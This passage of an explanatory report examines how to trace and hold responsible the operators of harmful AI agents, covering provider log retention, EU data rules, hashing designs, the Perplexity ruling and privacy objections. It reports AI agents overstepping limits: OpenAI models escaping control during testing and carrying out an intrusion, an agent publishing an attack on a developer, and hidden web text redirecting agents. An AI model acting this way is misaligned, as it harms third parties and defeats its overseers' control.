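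In June, OpenAI (2025) took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that nobody had produced evidence of users trying to hide what they had done, and that the plaintiffs had implicitly admitted that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant. It said the speculative benefit of keeping the data did not justify months of engineering work or the harm to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people, who had told ChatGPT about their relationships, finances and business plans.

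OpenAI's case was strongest on the API, where customers cannot ask it to delete particular logs before the 30 days are up. The worry about selective deletion therefore did not apply to them, but Wang kept the API in the order anyway. The limit on early deletion also helps with tracing, because Paul could not delete his provider's log as soon as Dana complained.

Stein left the order in force, and it lasted until the two sides reached an agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated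 with nearly ninety website domains that the plaintiffs had listed.

OpenAI had kept nearly everyone's chats for more than four months in case a few mattered to the lawsuit. Once the plaintiffs could name the accounts that interested them, a hold on only those accounts could be enough. This narrower hold is much closer to what an investigator needs than the broad one.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs but postponed deciding whether to punish it. In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a new motion for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had kept deleting chats after the order and had misled the court about its ability to search them. No ruling on that motion had come to light by early December.

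The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI keeps recent chats in searchable "30-day tables", then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. They say the compressed chats can't be searched. An OpenAI engineer declared in 2025 that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content and would need to build one. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI had already searched its API logs for examples in the *Times*'s complaint. If the plaintiffs are right about the tables, matching a victim's text to an account may be practical for only about a month, even when the text is kept much longer.

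### European log-keeping duties and their limits

The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep AI logs, but this duty would not cover most of the agents described so far. Under Articles 12 and 19, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically, and its provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to do the same with the logs they control. "High-risk" covers listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products.

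Paul's agent does none of these things. A company also does not take on the duty just by supplying a general-purpose model. The logs are meant to show whether the system works properly, so they do not have to identify an anonymous operator. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus package delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

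Data protection law limits how long providers can keep personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The regulation doesn't set a fixed period. A provider could justify a retention period by its need to detect abuse, but the possibility that police might someday want the data would be a weak reason for keeping everyone's prompts. California also bars businesses from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purposes they have disclosed.

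A government could get round this by legally requiring providers to keep records, as the EU did for telecoms companies in 2006. The EU's Court of Justice later struck down that law and has been limiting similar ones since.

| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Struck down the 2006 directive, which had required companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years |
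| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | Barred national laws that require general retention of this data to fight crime, but allowed targeted retention for serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Allowed general retention of IP addresses for serious crime, and orders to freeze existing data quickly |
| *SpaceNet* (2022) | Rejected a German law with much shorter periods, ten weeks for traffic data and four for location data |
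| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | Allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, if companies store them strictly apart from other data |

The 2024 case concerned a French agency that pursued people for sharing films and music. Copyright owners collected the IP addresses of file sharers, and the agency asked internet providers for the names. The court accepted this because an address and a name need not reveal much about a person's life if they are stored separately from other data. The agency needed prior review by a court or independent body only when repeated matches for the same person might reveal more.

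These rulings concern laws that make telecoms companies keep data, so they don't directly govern what a model provider chooses to log, but they suggest how a mandatory scheme for agents would fare. In 2014, the court found that the directive had not destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, partly because the retained data excluded content. A law requiring providers to keep everyone's prompts for six months would probably fail, because prompts are content, but one requiring them to keep login addresses and account identities in a separate store would have a much better chance.

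### Four designs compared

Providers don't have to treat all their records alike. Imagine that Dana reports a message 60 days after Paul's agent sent it.

| Design | What the provider could find on day 60 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 30 days | Nothing about the message | Fails whenever discovery is slow |
| Keep identity data longer than content | Paul's name and login addresses, if something else identifies his account | Cannot start from the text |
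| Keep hashes of the text for 180 days | The account whose model produced the message | Does not preserve his instructions |
| Freeze on notice | Everything, if the notice arrived within 30 days | Depends on someone noticing and knowing whom to notify |

Keeping identity data longer is close to what most companies already do, and it fits the European rulings best. It works well for police who have found an API key or a payment, but it would not help Dana, who has only text.

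The provider could fill that gap by deleting Paul's text after 30 days but keeping a hash of each reply with the account number. When Dana reported a message, the provider would hash it and look for a match in its records. A hash of the whole message would not match if Paul's software had changed even a comma, so the provider should instead hash short overlapping runs of words, known as shingles. A 20-word message contains 16 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and leaves 11 to match.

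Google already produces what it calls "anonymized shingles" from logs of one of its most capable models to analyse usage patterns. It does not describe using them to trace messages for victims, but tracing would use much the same technique.

Hashing saves little space, since 16 eight-byte hashes take up about as much room as the 20 words. It does give some privacy, because nobody can read the stored record directly, but short messages are as easy to recover by guessing and checking as hashed email addresses. Adding a secret key to the hashing would prevent this guessing by outsiders who stole the records without the key, but not by the provider. Hashes also can't be used to find semantic canaries.

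Freezing on notice puts the least data at risk, because the provider keeps extra records only when somebody complains. But Dana can't name the account she wants frozen. If the provider froze the whole log for the relevant hour, it would also keep other customers' records, as the *New York Times* order did on a larger scale. Instead, it could search for her message, preserve only the matching sessions and tell her nothing until she had a court order. This would avoid much of the harm to other customers if the provider searched before the text was deleted.

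The designs work better together. A provider could keep text for 30 days, hashes for 180 days and identity data for longer, and freeze a session's records when they matched a credible complaint. On the illustrative figures, with a mean delay of 45 days, the hashes would let the provider find the account in up to 98% of cases where the operator had used the model's words largely unaltered. The operator's instructions, which are the best evidence of intent, would still be available in only about half of those cases.

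## From the account holder to the person responsible

A provider's records name the account holder, who may not be the operator. To identify the operator, investigators need evidence of who was using the account when the harm happened. A court then needs a standard for deciding whether that person is legally responsible for the harm, and it may not hold them responsible for everything the agent did.

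### When the account holder is not the operator

An API key works for anyone who has a copy. If a thief runs an agent on a dental clinic's key, the model provider's log leads to the clinic. But the provider may have logged the network address behind each call. Calls from a server the clinic never rented, made while the clinic's own software was idle, suggest theft. So does a jump in spending that the clinic disputed at the time. Investigators can also follow up on the unfamiliar address. Guilty account holders can claim theft too, so investigators should check whether the clinic replaced the key once it noticed the problem, and whether the suspicious server had also been doing the clinic's ordinary work.

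Now suppose that forty people at a marketing firm share one key, and one of them uses it to harass a critic. The provider sees a single customer. The firm may know which computer sent each request, who had signed in and who was in the building. If someone started the agent by hand from the office on six different days, and each employee comes in on 60% of days, the number of innocent colleagues who would happen to be there on all six is:

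39 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 1.8

Attendance would therefore leave about two innocent people on the list with the operator. Ten such days would reduce that number to about 0.24, though colleagues who keep the same hours would raise it. A draft of the agent's instructions on one person's computer would be much better evidence.

If the account belongs to a reseller, the reseller's own records have to show which customer made the call.

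Account records can be more confusing when someone hired a developer to build the agent. A restaurant owner might pay a freelancer to build an agent that answers reviews, and the freelancer might open the accounts in his own name. Months later, the owner might be writing the agent's instructions while the model provider still charges the freelancer's card. The contract and messages between them can show who asked for what. The edit history of the instruction file can show who last changed it, and recent logins can show which of them could still have switched the agent off.

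When hidden text redirects an agent, the provider's log is the best evidence that the operator did not choose the harmful act. It would record the operator's ordinary instructions, then a web page containing the hidden command, then the act itself. The operator may still have been careless, for example by letting an agent that reads strangers' web pages also send out private files.

An intruder may also have used an innocent person's computer as a relay. Examining that computer may reveal the intruder's software and signs of outside connections, but no agent, prompts or API key. Evidence that the traffic continued while the owner was away and unable to control the computer would also help clear them.

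### What an IP address or account proves in court

American courts require stronger evidence from an IP address when the consequences for the subscriber are more serious. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2020), the D.C. Circuit let a film company seek a subscriber's name because it was at least plausible that the subscriber had shared the films. In *United States v. Perez* (2007), the Fifth Circuit held that an IP address gave police probable cause to search a house, even though an outsider might have used its Wi-Fi.

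An IP address alone is not enough to hold the subscriber liable. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced a download to the internet connection at an adult care home. It sued the subscriber, Thomas Gonzales, even though residents and visitors could also use the connection. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case and an order that the company pay about $17,000 towards his legal costs.

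Courts can also require evidence that an account belongs to the person it names. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors used a page on the Russian social network VK to connect a man to the email address that had sent a forged birth certificate. The page had his name and photograph, but nothing showed that he had made it, so the Second Circuit threw out his conviction.

These rulings protect people at trial, but a mistaken search or arrest harms them long before then. In 2011, English police arrested Nigel Lang, of Sheffield, on suspicion of possessing images of child abuse because someone had typed an extra digit into an IP address. The police later paid him £60,000. The same year, armed federal agents raided a house in Buffalo, New York, before learning that a neighbour had used the householder's open Wi-Fi.

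The same could happen to the holder of a stolen API key, or to a customer whose session a canary search wrongly matched. If nobody is in immediate danger and the providers have preserved their records, investigators can limit the damage by treating the account holder as a possible witness first. The clinic, for example, would probably help them find out who had been spending its money.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

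Once investigators know who ran the agent, it may still be unclear whether its acts count as that person's. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the first federal appeals ruling on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to agents. The Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

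The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can buy things on Amazon through a customer's own account when the customer asks. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and violated Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'.

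On 4 August, a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel vacated that injunction. The panel started with the word "whoever" in the statute. An agent is not a person, ZwillGen explains, so either Perplexity or the customer must have accessed Amazon. The panel took "access" to mean gaining entry to a computer, then looked at how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The panel concluded that the customer accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant" (quoted in Wu, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*).

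Amazon had argued that the access was Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed each step. That reasonably describes the technology, since the customer may have typed only one sentence. But because the statute carries criminal penalties, the panel resolved its ambiguities against liability. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading could expose customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

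The ruling is preliminary. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim, and the case went back to the district court. No final judgment was known by early December. According to HaystackID, the panel did not decide whether contract or tort law might make the operators of agents liable in other situations. It also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might be the one gaining entry.

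By the panel's reasoning, Paul, the invented harasser, is the one accessing the social platform, because his own harness connects to it, not the model provider. But ChatGPT's agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI runs, so the site receives its requests from OpenAI's machine. It would be odd if responsibility for the same instruction depended on which computer carried it out.

Wu would instead ask whose task the agent was doing. If it was the user's, the access would count as the user's, wherever the software ran. The provider would be responsible under the anti-hacking law if it used the session for its own purposes.

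Treating the user as the actor makes it more important to prove what the user asked for. HaystackID notes that much of that evidence may be on the provider's servers, and the provider may not be a party to the lawsuit. Federal rules require a party to produce records within its "possession, custody, or control". A user who can export a chat history probably controls it, but it is less clear whether the user controls the provider's internal log of the agent's steps. Some courts ask whether the user has a legal right to obtain such records, and others ask whether the user could get them in practice.

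### An operator who did not order or read the post

The panel answered who accessed a website, but that does not settle who has to pay for a harmful post. The agent MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, and its operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The table is based on the assumption that this claim is true.

| Possible basis for responsibility | Question for the court | Likely answer for Rathbun's operator |
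|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did the operator want this harm, or know it would follow? | No |
| Negligence | Did the operator take less care than a reasonable person would, and did that cause the harm? | Arguably yes, because the agent could publish without review and had orders to respond without asking |
| Control | Could the operator have prevented the harm or stopped it? | Yes, and the agent kept running for six days afterwards |
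| Setting the goal | Did the agent cause the harm while pursuing what the operator had asked for? | Partly, because the operator asked for bug fixes and blog posts, not an attack on someone who refused a fix |

Negligence is the most promising of these for a victim. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines publishing a defamatory statement as communicating it to a third person intentionally or by a negligent act. An operator who gives an agent a blog and never reads the posts could meet that definition. Control and goal-setting usually matter as evidence of negligence rather than as separate grounds for a claim.

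The operator's best reply is that nobody could have foreseen the attack. This was a fair point in February 2026, but it gets weaker with each publicised incident. Lines such as "Don't stand down" in the agent's personality file would weaken it further if the operator wrote or knew about them.

The operator has less excuse for what happened after the post appeared. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone had written insults about a woman on a tavern's washroom wall. Her husband asked the bartender to remove them, but they were still there later that evening. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the tavern's owner responsible for leaving them up. Rathbun's operator also left the post online after hearing about the reaction. A victim would still have to show that the post was defamatory and that the operator knew what it contained.

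Blaming the software has not worked well for companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to compensate the customer. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else shares the blame.

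### The state investigations of OpenAI

The states investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion already knew who the operator was, so they could start with what the company had known and how it had supervised its agents.

In their letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked the company to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. They also warned it not to punish staff who reported unlawful or harmful activities.

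Alabama followed on 20 August with a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes sixteen requests, with answers due on 14 September. The first is for the identity and contact details of every employee, officer and agent of OpenAI involved in the intrusion or in the tests that led to it. Another is for the identity of everyone who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. Even when a company admits that its AI agents did the damage, investigators may still want to know which people made the decisions. No published answer had been found by early December.

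California opened its own investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models.

On 16 November, California sued two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders that would let the state add other defendants later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and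 redacted messages.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's legal claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. The claims do not depend on OpenAI having wanted the intrusion. The state is seeking a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

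OpenAI disputes that it deserves to be singled out. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Other labs' difficulties may show that the problem is hard to solve, but they also make it harder to argue that nobody foresaw it.

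The two sides may also disagree about what OpenAI noticed, and when. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert the day before the companies compared records. A court may have to settle this, because a company is easier to call negligent if it missed its own warnings. No ruling on the state's claims had become public by early December.

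### Whether the model provider or software maker shares the blame

OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so its case does not show how a court would divide responsibility between separate parties. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, thinks developers have a duty in either role. When he announced the subpoena, he said companies offering advanced models have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that the models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks.

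A practical argument supports extending that duty to other harms. A model provider chooses how to train the model, can test it before release and block some requests. The maker of a harness chooses its default settings, such as the OpenClaw instruction that lets an agent revise its own personality file. A hobbyist may understand none of this. The provider is also easy to find and able to pay, so a victim who cannot identify the operator would at least have someone to sue.

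Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* uses two copyright cases to suggest where a toolmaker's responsibility might begin. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), the court did not treat an internet company as the copier when its computers automatically copied whatever users posted. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held Aereo responsible for illegally streaming television programmes. Subscribers started each stream by pressing a button, but Aereo had built its whole system to provide those streams.

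By this reasoning, the maker of a general harness is closer to Netcom, and someone who sells an agent designed to harass people is closer to Aereo. Perplexity's position is less clear, because Amazon says the company changed how the Assistant identified itself after Amazon began blocking it, which could count as designing the tool to defeat a particular barrier. The Ninth Circuit did not resolve that dispute.

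People who would hold the operator responsible can reply that a general tool has many lawful uses, and that the operator chose to use it this way. The provider of Paul's model saw requests for short replies to social media posts and could not see where the replies went. If it were liable for every insult its model drafted, it would have a strong reason to monitor all its customers much more closely. The developers of a free harness have even less control, because they cannot switch off a copy that someone has already installed. Operators who expected the provider to pay damages would also have less reason to supervise their agents.

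These replies work well for Paul, who wanted the harm, but less well for the company whose retention agent drifts into harassment, because the company's instructions were lawful and the model's behaviour may have been the main cause. Product liability law may suit such a case better than the anti-hacking law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Florida judge who declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech also allowed claims that the app was a defective product to proceed.

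From 9 December 2026, revised European Union rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. The rules cover medically recognised psychological harm and destroyed data but not damage to reputation, so Dana might have a claim but Shambaugh would not. They also exempt free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might protect the makers of a harness like OpenClaw.

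A court can divide the blame among the operator, the model provider and the maker of the harness, but to do that it needs to know what the operator asked for and what the model and the harness added. A victim who sues the provider therefore doesn't have to find the operator's name, but still needs the agent's instructions and logs.

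## Privacy and anonymity objections, and replies

Provider records that would let Dana find Paul, the invented man whose agent harasses her, would also identify customers who have harmed nobody. Opponents of tracing worry about who will demand or steal these records, and about what people will stop doing because the records exist. They also doubt that identity checks catch the right people.

### Records turned against critics

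The first objection has three premises.

1. A company that can identify a harmful operator can identify any other customer.
2. Governments sometimes want to identify people because those people criticised them.
3. The law does not reliably stop them from getting the records.

If all three premises are true, better tracing records also make it easier for governments to find their critics. The first is hard to dispute, and events in the United States in 2026 provide evidence on the other two.

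On 7 January, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. A Reddit user posted comments about the officer. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, then sent Reddit an administrative summons for the user's details under a customs law. Agencies can issue these summonses without a judge. Reddit told the user, whose lawyers challenged the summons in court, and the government withdrew it on 27 March, according to EFF's list of such demands. Four days later, federal prosecutors issued a grand jury subpoena for the user's data, which The Intercept (2026) revealed in April.

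Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026) describes the same sequence for an X user. This user had posted an address that was already circulating online and a remark about donating to the officer, which the user's lawyer calls sarcastic. Prosecutors wanted names, addresses and banking information, and told the companies to deliver the records to an ICE office. They did not tell either user what offence they were investigating.

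In June, Chief Judge James Boasberg refused to quash the Reddit subpoena or unseal the case, according to *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026), a statement from the user's lawyers at the Civil Liberties Defense Center. The user's appeal was pending in late October, according to Trujillo's *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (2026). No ruling on that appeal or on the X user's challenge was publicly known by early December.

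On 16 November, four users of Bluesky, Instagram and X sued to stop what prosecutors call "Investigation 18". In its press release *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), the ACLU, the civil liberties group representing them, counts 35 grand jury subpoenas in the court filings and suggests that the true number is far higher. The government must reply by 14 December, and Judge Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

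ICE denies trying to suppress speech. Robinson (2026), in *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, quotes its spokesperson as saying it investigates "all credible threats" to its staff and their families. That explanation deserves some weight, because one plaintiff wrote "Burn ICE to the ground", the X user posted an address, and investigators often can't judge how dangerous a speaker is until they know who it is. But it doesn't explain some of the other demands well. One on EFF's list concerned a retired man in Philadelphia who had emailed criticism to a prosecutor. Homeland Security withdrew that subpoena too after he challenged it.

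The third premise also holds up fairly well. A private plaintiff who wants to unmask a critic generally has to show a judge some evidence first, but a prosecutor can issue a grand jury subpoena without asking a judge. A user who objects has to prove that the subpoena is unreasonable or oppressive. Bonnie Greenberg, a federal prosecutor for 37 years, told Bloomberg Government that she had seen only one individual try, and that person lost. In a 2017 case about anonymous reviewers on the job site Glassdoor, the Ninth Circuit held that such a subpoena stands unless the investigation is in bad faith, which helps explain why the ACLU's lawyers emphasise bad faith.

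Courts sometimes find that a subpoena has an improper purpose. *Court quashes DOJ’s retaliatory subpoena of AG Ellison’s Office* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a federal judge threw out Justice Department subpoenas to state officials and called their stated purpose "risible". But those officials had government lawyers and an argument about states' rights that an anonymous commenter can't use.

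The best reply is that abusive demands call for stricter law on access to records. The platforms already had the records prosecutors wanted, so banning canaries or identity checks would not have protected the Reddit user. Dana has rights too, and she needs somebody to be able to identify Paul.

This reply works for records that companies keep anyway, but not for new ones. If Reddit had checked every user's passport, the subpoena would have produced a verified name, when it might otherwise have produced only a throwaway email address. The companies with verified names also complied quickly. According to EFF, PayPal and its subsidiary Venmo disclosed data about a Minnesota racial justice organisation within 13 days, and T-Mobile disclosed data about a journalist and others on the day of the demand. The objection is therefore much stronger against universal identity checks than against a short-lived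 log.

### Whether identity checks chill lawful speech

Opponents of identity checks also argue that the checks do harm even if nobody ever demands the identity records. They say that people have a right to speak and read anonymously, and that some will avoid lawful but sensitive subjects if the provider knows who they are.

The right to anonymous speech is well established in the United States. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Westerville, Ohio, against a proposed school tax, some without her name. Ohio fined her $100 under a law that required leaflets like hers to carry a name. The US Supreme Court overturned the fine in 1995 in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, calling anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". The FEC, the US election regulator, notes in its summary of the case that the Court also connected anonymity with protecting unpopular people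 from retaliation.

The decision in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* has limits. Ohio's law was unusually broad, since it covered true statements by individuals acting alone, months before a vote. The Court accepted that people can abuse anonymity to hide fraud. Scalia (1995), dissenting, pointed out that every state except California had some law of this kind. The First Amendment restricts governments, so OpenAI does not violate it by asking a customer for a passport.

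A law that forced OpenAI to ask users who they are would be harder to defend, even though a provider's file is confidential and McIntyre's name would have been visible to every reader. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down a village's permit system for door-to-door campaigners, partly because applicants had to give their names to officials. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, even though the check also burdens adults who may lawfully view them. A universal identity requirement for AI models would affect far more speech than the Texas law, and courts could reasonably treat it more strictly.

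The best-known measurements of chilling effects compare behavior before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Their readership fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and the longer-term trend also turned downward. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had people rate 282 search terms for sensitivity and compared Google searches before and after the revelations. Users in eleven countries searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

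These studies are good evidence that people read less about sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching, but they don't measure the effect of identity checks. The closest evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. Lang, Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, found that in states that require these checks by law, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that ignored the laws rose by 48%. Pornhub had blocked visitors from most of those states instead of checking them, so the 51% doesn't show how many people refused to identify themselves. No published study appears to have measured the effect of identity checks at a model provider.

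Harassment silences people too. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of American adults said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed online. The figure is self-reported, and not all of the harassers were anonymous, but that is still a lot of people. Dana, whose speech is as lawful as McIntyre's, might stop posting altogether.

Nobody has measured the two effects on a common scale. Lawmakers can partly avoid the conflict by having the social platform check the identity of people behind automated bulk posting, while the model provider lets people ask questions without proving who they are. The check would then fall mostly on conduct like Paul's, whose agent sends forty messages a day to someone who doesn't want them. People could still ask "how to escape an abusive relationship", which EFF gives as an example of a prompt they might be afraid to type if they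 had no privacy. The platform's check would miss agents that do their harm elsewhere, for instance by email.

### Stolen identity documents

Any company that checks passports may end up storing copies of them, which thieves want and sometimes steal. Customers can't replace a face or a date of birth as they can a stolen card number, so identity checks expose honest people to harm that may last for years.

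In July 2025, intruders obtained about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which American women warn each other about men they have dated. The images included some 13,000 selfies and photo documents that women had submitted to prove who they were, and the theft exposed users to harassment. Tea said it had kept the data to meet law enforcement requirements on preventing cyberbullying, which is almost the same purpose a provider would have in storing identity documents to help trace harassers.

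That October, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, though the attackers claimed to have far more. Many of those users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age.

The risk grows with the number of companies that run their own checks. Suppose each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year and the risks are independent. A customer who has shown a passport to ten of them has a chance of

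1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

that at least one copy leaks that year. The 2% is only illustrative, but the multiplication explains why a single well-guarded checker may be safer than ten ordinary ones, even though a breach there would affect more people at once.

A provider doesn't need to keep the passport scan and selfie it uses to verify a customer. Investigators mostly need the verified name, with enough detail about the document to confirm it later. The provider could record the name, the type of document, the issuing country and the result of the check, then delete the images. This would sharply reduce what a thief could do with the file, but it would also make a forgery harder to prove, because nobody could examine the images again. For most accounts, the protection against theft seems to outweigh that drawback.

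### People without documents, cards or addresses

Some honest people can't pass an identity check. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. University of Maryland researchers found that in 2023 nearly 21 million voting-age American citizens had no current driving licence, though many had another document. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found that 4.2% of American households had no bank account that year. Refugees, homeless people and people who have fled a violent home are more likely to be in these groups. If AI providers required a document, a card and a stable address, these people would lose access without having done anything wrong.

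The harm is currently small because OpenAI customers who fail its check keep the access they already had. It would grow if OpenAI applied its strict document rules to ordinary models.

Supporters of identity checks can propose other routes, such as letting a charity or a local official vouch for someone. India's national identity scheme allowed this, but only about 0.03% of its members had enrolled through such an "introducer", according to figures released in 2015. This may be because few people needed the option or because few could find someone to vouch for them. Either way, a formal right to an alternative is weak evidence that excluded people will gain access.

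This objection is the hardest of the five to answer if checks are universal. Appealing to victims' rights doesn't answer it, because denying a refugee access to a model does nothing for Dana. Limiting checks to a few high-risk functions answers it fairly well.

### Careful wrongdoers and everyone else

The last objection is that the check mostly burdens people whom nobody needs to trace. Everyone has to pass it and bear the privacy risk and a share of the cost to business, while a determined wrongdoer gets around it.

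South Korea tried something close to universal checks in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The country's communications regulator found that abusive comments had fallen by less than one percentage point. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in 2012, partly because users had moved to foreign sites and the benefits were unclear.

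The usual reply is that many harmful operators are careless and have no reason to hide. Even those who hide make mistakes, as the forum administrator on Tor did.

This is true, but it is a stronger argument for keeping ordinary records than for checking passports. Suppose that of 100 harmful operators, 60 give their real details, 25 would give a false name but wouldn't use a forged document, and 15 would use any means necessary to avoid being identified. Investigators can already reach the 60 through the account. A passport check would help them reach at most 25 more, and fewer if some of those 25 paid with their own bank cards. Nobody knows the real proportions. If the middle group is large, checks are much more useful, and Paul may well belong to that group.

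### Which safeguards answer which objections

The six safeguards below deal with different objections, so no single one is enough.

| Safeguard | Objection it helps with | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Court approval before disclosure | Use against critics | Theft, exclusion, avoidance by careful wrongdoers; some chilling |
| Notice to the user | Use against critics | Secret demands, users who can't afford a lawyer, and the other four objections |
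| Searches run inside the provider | Exposure of unrelated customers | False matches, demands for the matched name, chilling |
| Identity held by a separate body and released on order | Theft from providers, casual misuse, some chilling | A government that can compel the body; exclusion |
| Credentials that prove a fact without a name | Chilling and theft | Exclusion, borrowed credentials, and no name for the victim |
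| Audit logs and transparency reports | Hidden misuse | Everything, until someone reads them and acts |

A judge's review helps most if it comes before disclosure. In the Reddit case, a judge became involved only because the user objected, and the user could object only because Reddit had notified them. Legislators could require prosecutors to get a judge's approval before obtaining a user's records whenever the suspected offence consists of speech. That would slow Dana's case a little, but her evidence is strong, so she would probably get approval.

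Notice protects users only when the provider can legally give it and the user has help responding. The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user* reports that the subpoena included an instruction not to disclose it. In another case, the D.C. Circuit (2025) described a nondisclosure order that had kept X from telling users about a grand jury subpoena. The government had the order lifted only after X appealed. The Civil Liberties Defense Center's *Reddit User Pushes Back Against Illegal DHS Surveillance* says that most people who receive a notice lack the money or legal expertise to fight.

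**Searches inside the provider.** Under the canary protocol, police would see only the matching sessions. But a provider able to search its logs for Dana's messages could use the same kind of search to find a slogan. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies should refuse overbroad demands for prompts from the start, so that these don't multiply as geofence warrants did at Google. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* for 2026 gives the company some room to refuse, because it requires legal process to be consistent with international human rights norms.

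No judge oversees private searches, either. According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. About 398,000 users appealed, and 42,000 of them, roughly one in nine, won. Those bans were for every kind of violation, but the success rate is a reason to offer an appeal to anyone a canary search identifies.

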